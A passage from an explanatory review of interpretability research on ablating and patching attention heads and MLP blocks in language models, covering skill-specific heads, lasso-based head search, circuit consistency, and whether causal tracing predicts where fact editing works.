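The formulas assume that changing one component doesn't change the others' contributions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that this assumption fails in GPT-2's name circuit, where interactions make patching miss some components and exaggerate the importance of others.

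### An error that reverses when more is removed

In the network that had lost one head, Khemais also removed the MLP block in the same layer. This reversed the error, and the network answered 99.7% of plain questions correctly but wrongly looked up the coded symbol on 97.7% of coded ones.

The network answers plain questions almost perfectly with both the head and the MLP block removed, so the head can't be what holds the skill of plain lookup. A researcher who removed only the head and tested only plain questions might have concluded that it was, because accuracy falls to 7% or less.

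Simple addition can produce such a reversal. Suppose the head adds 4 on plain questions and 0 on coded ones, while the MLP block adds −3 on both and the rest of the network adds 1 on both.

| Parts removed | Plain score | Coded score | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | Applies the right rule to each |
| Head | −2 | −2 | Decodes every symbol |
| Head and MLP block | 1 | 1 | Looks up every symbol directly |

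Only the head distinguishes the two kinds of question. Without it, the network applies one rule to everything, and the constant contributions of the other parts determine which rule. Khemais's measurements are compatible with this account. Averaged over the two kinds of question, the removed parts' contribution had a magnitude of 6.3 and the intact network's score had a magnitude of 4.2, so removing those parts could reverse the score's sign. Interaction between the head and the MLP block may also have had an effect.

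### A threshold that failed on new cases

Khemais tested when the additive picture can be trusted. For each set of removed components, the study measured the largest gap between the edited network's actual score and the score predicted by holding the other contributions fixed. It also checked whether the predictions matched the edited network's answers on at least 90% of inputs and came within 10 percentage points of its rate of each kind of error.

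The first 14 sets of removed components suggested a threshold. The predictions passed whenever the gap was below 6.78 and failed whenever it was above 9.95, with no cases in between. Khemais kept this rule fixed and tested every possible set in the same five networks, which added 25 sets. Nine of the 39 sets broke the rule, including six of the new ones. Seven sets fell in the range that had been empty. Three of the original 14 changed sides when Khemais remeasured them on fresh inputs.

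A weaker relationship held up, with predictions right less often when the gap was larger. The rank correlation was −0.83 over all 39 sets and −0.85 over the 25 new ones. The failed threshold concerned how far the theory could be trusted, not how much accuracy a network would lose. Still, a cutoff for performance cliffs chosen after seeing the results would need the same test on new cases.

Khemais repeated part of the study on a new network that looked up either the value for a key or the key for a value. The correlation was −0.90 over 15 sets of components, and in eight cases removing more components reversed the error. These results come from a single network, and Khemais had to relax the rule for choosing components to get enough sets.

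### Tests in a larger model

In a companion preprint, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) moved from networks trained for the purpose to an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and tested it on the name task used with GPT-2. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais searched for the six heads or MLP blocks whose patching best restored the right answer, then set all six to zero and measured how much of the score difference between the two versions of the prompt remained.

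| Names | Share of the score difference restored by patching | Share left after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 100% | 25% |
| Alice and Bob | 96% | 22% |
| Sarah and Tom | 100% | 17% |
| Anna and Mike | 100% | 76% |
| Lucy and Sam | 67% | 40% |

For the name pair Anna and Mike, patching six components restored the answer completely, but zeroing the same six left three quarters of the difference in place. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause is the difference between contrast and level, self-repair, or further components that the search didn't find. Khemais calls the result mixed. Interactions were measurable for three of the name pairs, where they were 7 to 33% of the sum of the separate effects. But they involved components in different layers, and the theory doesn't limit the size of interactions between layers.

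Jiang's erasure experiments used models with at most 160 million parameters, and neither preprint tested a collapse in arithmetic or reasoning. Qwen-2.5-7B without layer 23 would be a natural case for a refitted probe. The model writes that 120/0.4 is 2,400, and a probe trained on many such divisions could show whether the correct quotient is still readable in a later layer. If it is, the missing layer was not the only place where the model could do the division, and at least part of the failure is in getting the result into the answer.

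## Attention heads whose loss harms one skill and spares others

A claim about where a network holds a skill is most convincing when removing a few components ruins that skill and spares others. Bair and colleagues report such cases for four skills (mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing) in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each skill, they set the outputs of five attention heads to zero.

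| Model | GSM8K, before → after | MBPP, before → after | Points lost on general tests (mathematics heads / programming heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | 32.2% → 25.3% | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | 46.2% → 35.8% | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | 58.4% → 46.7% | 1.0 / 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | 53.6% → 4.6% | 0.7 / 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | 37.6% → 2.7% | 1.0 / 3.7 |
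| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | 36.0% → 0.0% | 0.2 / 2.2 |

(MBPP is a set of short programming problems. The last column averages four multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests: HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU.)

Zero ablation of the five chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 points. Removing five random heads lowered it by only 6 points on average, so the damage depended on which heads were removed. Mean ablation of the chosen heads still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so little of the damage came from setting their outputs to zero.

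### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. A stepwise search would remove each head in turn, permanently remove the one whose loss does the most harm, and then test all the others again. Finding five heads this way takes about 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues used a shortcut from compressed sensing, a group of methods that use a few measurements to reconstruct a signal that is mostly zeros.

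1. They draw about 100 random sets of heads, balanced so that each head appears in roughly the same number of sets.
2. They disable one set at a time and record the model's accuracy on 100 questions.
3. They look for numbers x, one per head, that best predict the recorded scores.
4. They take the five heads with the most negative x.

The prediction in the third step is a plain sum:

predicted accuracy = baseline + the sum of x over the disabled heads

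With M sets, the method chooses the baseline and the values of x that minimize

(1/2M) × Σ (recorded accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ × Σ |x|

The second term penalizes large values of x and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This form of regression is called the lasso, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A small example shows how it can find a head without testing any head alone. Suppose the intact model scores 80%.

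| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | 80% |
| B and C | 50% |
| C and D | 50% |
| D and A | 80% |

Only C is missing from both of the bad runs, and losing B and D does no harm when C is present. An x of −30 for C and zero for the others predicts all four scores.

The real estimates are much rougher. In the GSM8K search on Llama-3.1-8B, each run disabled about 20 heads, so each head was disabled in only about two of the 100 runs. Bair and colleagues compared the result with the top five heads from a search that removed every head once. On average, the lasso found a third of those five with 100 runs and just over half with 300. They think the disagreement matters little, because two heads account for 35 points of the drop and the rest are less important.

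### When heads have substitutes

The method assumes that few heads matter for a skill and that their effects roughly add up. It treats interactions between heads as noise. Backup heads violate the assumption that effects add up.

If two heads can substitute for each other, performance drops only when both are missing, and the search would rarely include such a run. If each head is missing from two of 100 runs, the chance that at least one run lacks both is about 4%. In the other 96% of searches, neither head shows any effect. A search like this could easily fail to find GPT-2's name movers.

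Heads that work in a chain are easier to find. Removing either of two chained heads does the full damage, so both get a strongly negative x. Adding their x values predicts twice the real loss when both are missing, but the ranking still identifies them. The method is therefore better at finding heads without substitutes than at finding every head that contributes.

Bair and colleagues did not test for backups directly, but their comparison of search methods on Llama-3.1-8B bears on the question.

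| Skill | Points lost: stepwise search | Points lost: every head removed once | Points lost: lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The stepwise search did the most damage on every skill. Because it measures the remaining heads again after each removal, it can find a head that matters only after another is removed. It also avoids choosing a second head from a chain of heads that an earlier removal already broke, so its advantage doesn't prove that there are backup heads.

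Some of the rhyming heads may be able to partly replace each other, though nobody has tested this. The stepwise search chose heads 28 and 29 in layer 0 and heads 4 and 5 in layer 18, while the one-pass search found only one head of each pair. The heads in each pair share some of their weights, which makes it plausible that one can partly replace the other.

ProxySPEX, a rival method, estimates interactions. Bair and colleagues matched its result on GSM8K with fewer evaluations and concluded that they didn't need to model interactions. But they ran ProxySPEX on only three layers and with a tenth of the evaluations its developers had used, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much interactions matter.

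### Testing how specific the heads are

One weakness of the general tests in the first table is that they are all multiple choice, whereas GSM8K requires written working, in which a small loss of reliability can compound over many steps. Nepal and colleagues' comparison of mathematics with trivia had a similar problem.

A test on short sums largely answers this objection for Llama-3.1-8B, showing that the model needs these heads for calculation. Removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered its accuracy on the Arithmetic dataset from 85.3% to 25.1%, although these questions leave little room for errors to compound. Removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37 points, but on the general tests by only 0.2.

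In Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the five GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score by more than two thirds but lowered Arithmetic accuracy only from 51.7% to 49.7%. The search with Arithmetic also found five entirely different heads. The GSM8K heads apparently help with some part of word problems other than calculation, so calling both sets "mathematics heads" hides the difference.

Even in the larger model, the heads may not do the calculating. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues had already studied the two most important heads in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). One usually attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They resemble component A in the three-part addition network, which picks out the numbers for another component to add.

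The apparent location of a skill also depends on whether heads or whole layers are removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, four of the five heads listed for GSM8K are in the first two layers and the fifth is in layer 20. None is in layer 23, whose removal eliminated most of the model's accuracy in mathematics. Both results can be right, because a model may need many parts for one skill, but they can't both identify the only place where it does mathematics.

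The heads are specific to one skill partly because of how Bair and colleagues chose them. Their search also found heads that affect many skills, which they called universal heads and excluded. Removing one of these, in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowers the GSM8K score by 77 points, more than removing all five mathematics heads together. Without it, the model often repeats a single sentence of its working. A rule that located mathematical skill wherever removal did the most damage would therefore have chosen this head first.

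Removing this head hardly affects rhyming or swearing, so someone who compared GSM8K only with those two could easily have called it a mathematics head. The detailed results leave a similar gap for the heads the team kept, because they include scores for each set only on its own skill and the general tests. Showing a double dissociation between mathematics and programming would require testing each set on both skills.

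### A head for an answer format

The clearest case of a misleading label comes from a test of dangerous knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that researchers use to study how to remove hazardous knowledge from models. Removing a single head from Llama-3.2-1B had these effects:

| Test | Intact | One head removed |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 56.5% | 26.0% |
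| WMDP, chemistry | 43.6% | 26.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 36.4% | 22.4% |
| MMLU | 45.9% | 24.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.1% | 38.0% |

Guessing scores 25% on the first four tests. Scores on WMDP and MMLU both fell to chance, though MMLU covers many harmless subjects, while scores on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, did not change. A developer who ran only WMDP would miss these other results and might think the model had lost its dangerous knowledge.

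Bair and colleagues suggest that the head serves the multiple-choice format that WMDP and MMLU share. Without the head, the model may still have the knowledge and lack only its usual way of answering these tests. Asking the same questions without answer options would help settle this. The team found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B, and no method produced a large drop on WMDP in that model.

The swearing test counts swear words in the answers to 12 prompts. Removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B cut the count by 82%, but the count would fall just as far if the model still stored the words but wrote them less often.

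### Circuits that recur but serve every task

Li and Subramani found that heads and MLP blocks chosen for one task were hardly specific to it, which seems to contradict Bair and colleagues. They also asked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur across examples of a task. A circuit could pass the necessity test on average and still describe few individual examples well.

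For 1,000 examples of each task, they estimated from gradients how much patching each component would change the answer, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that made this list in at least half of the examples. Then

consistency = average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

If an example's circuit has 70 components and 63 of them are also in the task's circuit, the example's share is 90%. Each cell below has two figures, one for each method of estimating importance.

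| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra harm to the circuit's own task, zero ablation | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |
| Extra harm to the circuit's own task, mean ablation | 1.6 / 6.9 points | 36.1 / 30.7 points |

The neurons rarely recur. The larger components do, but they aren't specific to one skill as the neurons are. This difference also holds under mean ablation, so it doesn't depend on setting activations to zero.

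The make-up of the larger circuits explains much of the conflict with Bair and colleagues. Under one of the two methods, the circuit for an average addition problem in Llama-3.2-3B included 42 of the model's 672 heads and all 28 of its MLP blocks. A model without most of its MLP blocks can do almost nothing, whichever task they were chosen for. It is also unclear how a random control could match this mix of heads and MLP blocks, since there are no MLP blocks outside the circuit to choose from.

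Bair and colleagues removed five heads and no MLP blocks. Their claim that a few heads are specific to one skill is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that larger circuits full of MLP blocks mostly are not. The exception among those larger circuits was addition, which is also the closest the two studies come to testing the same skill, so their results agree there.

Their result still rules out the common shortcut of running a circuit-finding method on one task and treating whatever it returns as the mechanism for that task. The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits that the same method found for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%.

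The neuron results raise a different difficulty. If the neurons that matter for one sum mostly differ from those that matter for the next, no fixed set of neurons holds addition, even though damage to the few that recur is quite specific. The name task is an extreme example. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tested features, which are directions that a separately trained network picks out of the residual stream. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that determine the name change with the example.

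None of their six tasks requires a long written answer, and their models have at most 4 billion parameters. Larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Heads whose removal improves a score

Two members of Bair's team later helped search for heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. In the preprint *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) removed each head alone, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing all 175 sets of one, two or three of those ten. They then tested the best set on questions that the search had not used.

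Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of three models and four tests. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on short sums, from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other gains were between 1.3 and 6.3 points.

Using new questions guards against heads that looked good only by luck. Some gains are small, though, and the preprint gives no margins of error. A 1.6-point rise on MBPP, for example, is eight problems out of 500. But if all the gains were noise, about half of the 12 results should have been losses.

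To show how successful training could produce such a head, Nguyen and colleagues analyse a small attention model that learns two tasks. The inputs for both tasks contain a signal U. Task A requires the model to ignore U, and task B requires it to multiply U by, say, 2. The model must use the same multiplier for both tasks, so training settles on a compromise.

| | Multiplier for U | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
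|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the head that carries U | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Training from small random starting weights provably concentrates each signal in one of the three heads. With probability 4/9, the head that carries U carries neither of the other two signals. Removing that head then makes the model perfect at A and much worse at B, even though the intact model is the best possible compromise between the tasks.

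This head carries U, which one task requires and the other doesn't, so it would be odd to say that the head holds an inability to do task A. Removing it can lower or raise performance, depending on the task and on what the rest of the network does, so neither result alone describes the head. The same problem arose with the digit classifier that got better at fives after losing a unit.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that conflicts like this explain the gains in real language models. Their results table reports each set of heads only on the task it was chosen for, so it doesn't show whether performance on other tasks fell. The gains could also have simpler explanations. If a model answers "yes" too often on BoolQ, removing a head that makes "yes" more likely would raise accuracy without improving reading comprehension.

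In experiments by Bair and colleagues, removing one of the heads that Llama-3.2-3B needs for MMLU made the model write 40% more swear words. Gregory would presumably have warned against concluding that the head's function is to suppress swearing.

### Editing facts away from their apparent location

A correct claim about where a model holds something ought to help someone who wants to change the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers that seem to contain it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

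To find those layers they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The experimenter then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks, five in the main experiments, and measures how much of the probability returns:

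tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

If restoring some blocks brought "Seattle" back to 50%, their tracing effect would be 49.9/92.2, or 0.54.

Separately, the team edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer. They tried nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer:

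rewrite score = (probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

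These figures alone would be weak evidence against tracing. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

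One goal, making the model give the true answer even when the subject was noisy, was designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped most with this goal, but still added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. The residual stream makes this plausible. An edit in a later layer can add a stronger signal for the new answer, while an edit in an earlier layer can change what the following layers receive. A successful edit therefore shows that the fact can be changed from that layer, but not that the model stored it there.

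Tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the model, not where changing the weights will work best, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Li and Janson found in GPT-2 XL that tracing can also point to different places depending on how the experimenter hides the subject. Hase and colleagues got the same result when they repeated their main test by zeroing vectors instead of adding noise.

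In later work, causal measurements closely matched the best layers for editing in the diffusion model LLaDA but matched them poorly in Dream, so whether knowing a location helps with editing may depend on the model.

How much the location matters may also depend on what counts as success. Hase and colleagues count an edit as successful if it changes the probability of an answer, which an edit can do by overriding the original information without removing it. Unlearning has to remove the information so that nobody can recover it, and in Boglioni and colleagues' experiment it worked much better when aimed at the true location.

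However, Boglioni and colleagues chose that location themselves, so they did not have to infer it from a drop in performance. Their result gives engineers a reason to look for the true location, but it does not show that ablation would find it.

### How much of the claim holds for the mathematics heads

Bair and colleagues' evidence is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B, where two mathematics tests, random controls and mean ablation all support the claim that a few heads are necessary for calculation. Removing these heads also harms mathematics more than it harms performance on the four general tests, but the researchers have not yet shown the same for programming.

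The heads for a task are not sufficient on their own. When the team kept them and disabled most of the others, performance was poor. The team says that other critical processing happens elsewhere, and describes the heads as carrying out skills rather than storing facts. The results are therefore good evidence that this model needs these heads far more for arithmetic than for answering general questions, but they don't establish that mathematical reasoning is located in these heads.

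A patching experiment could show what the most important heads contribute. Suppose a researcher records the output of the head that attends to the first number during a run on "47 + 63" and pastes it into a run on "52 + 31". If the head supplies the first number, the answer should move towards 78, which is 47 + 31. If it supplies the finished sum, the answer should move towards 110.
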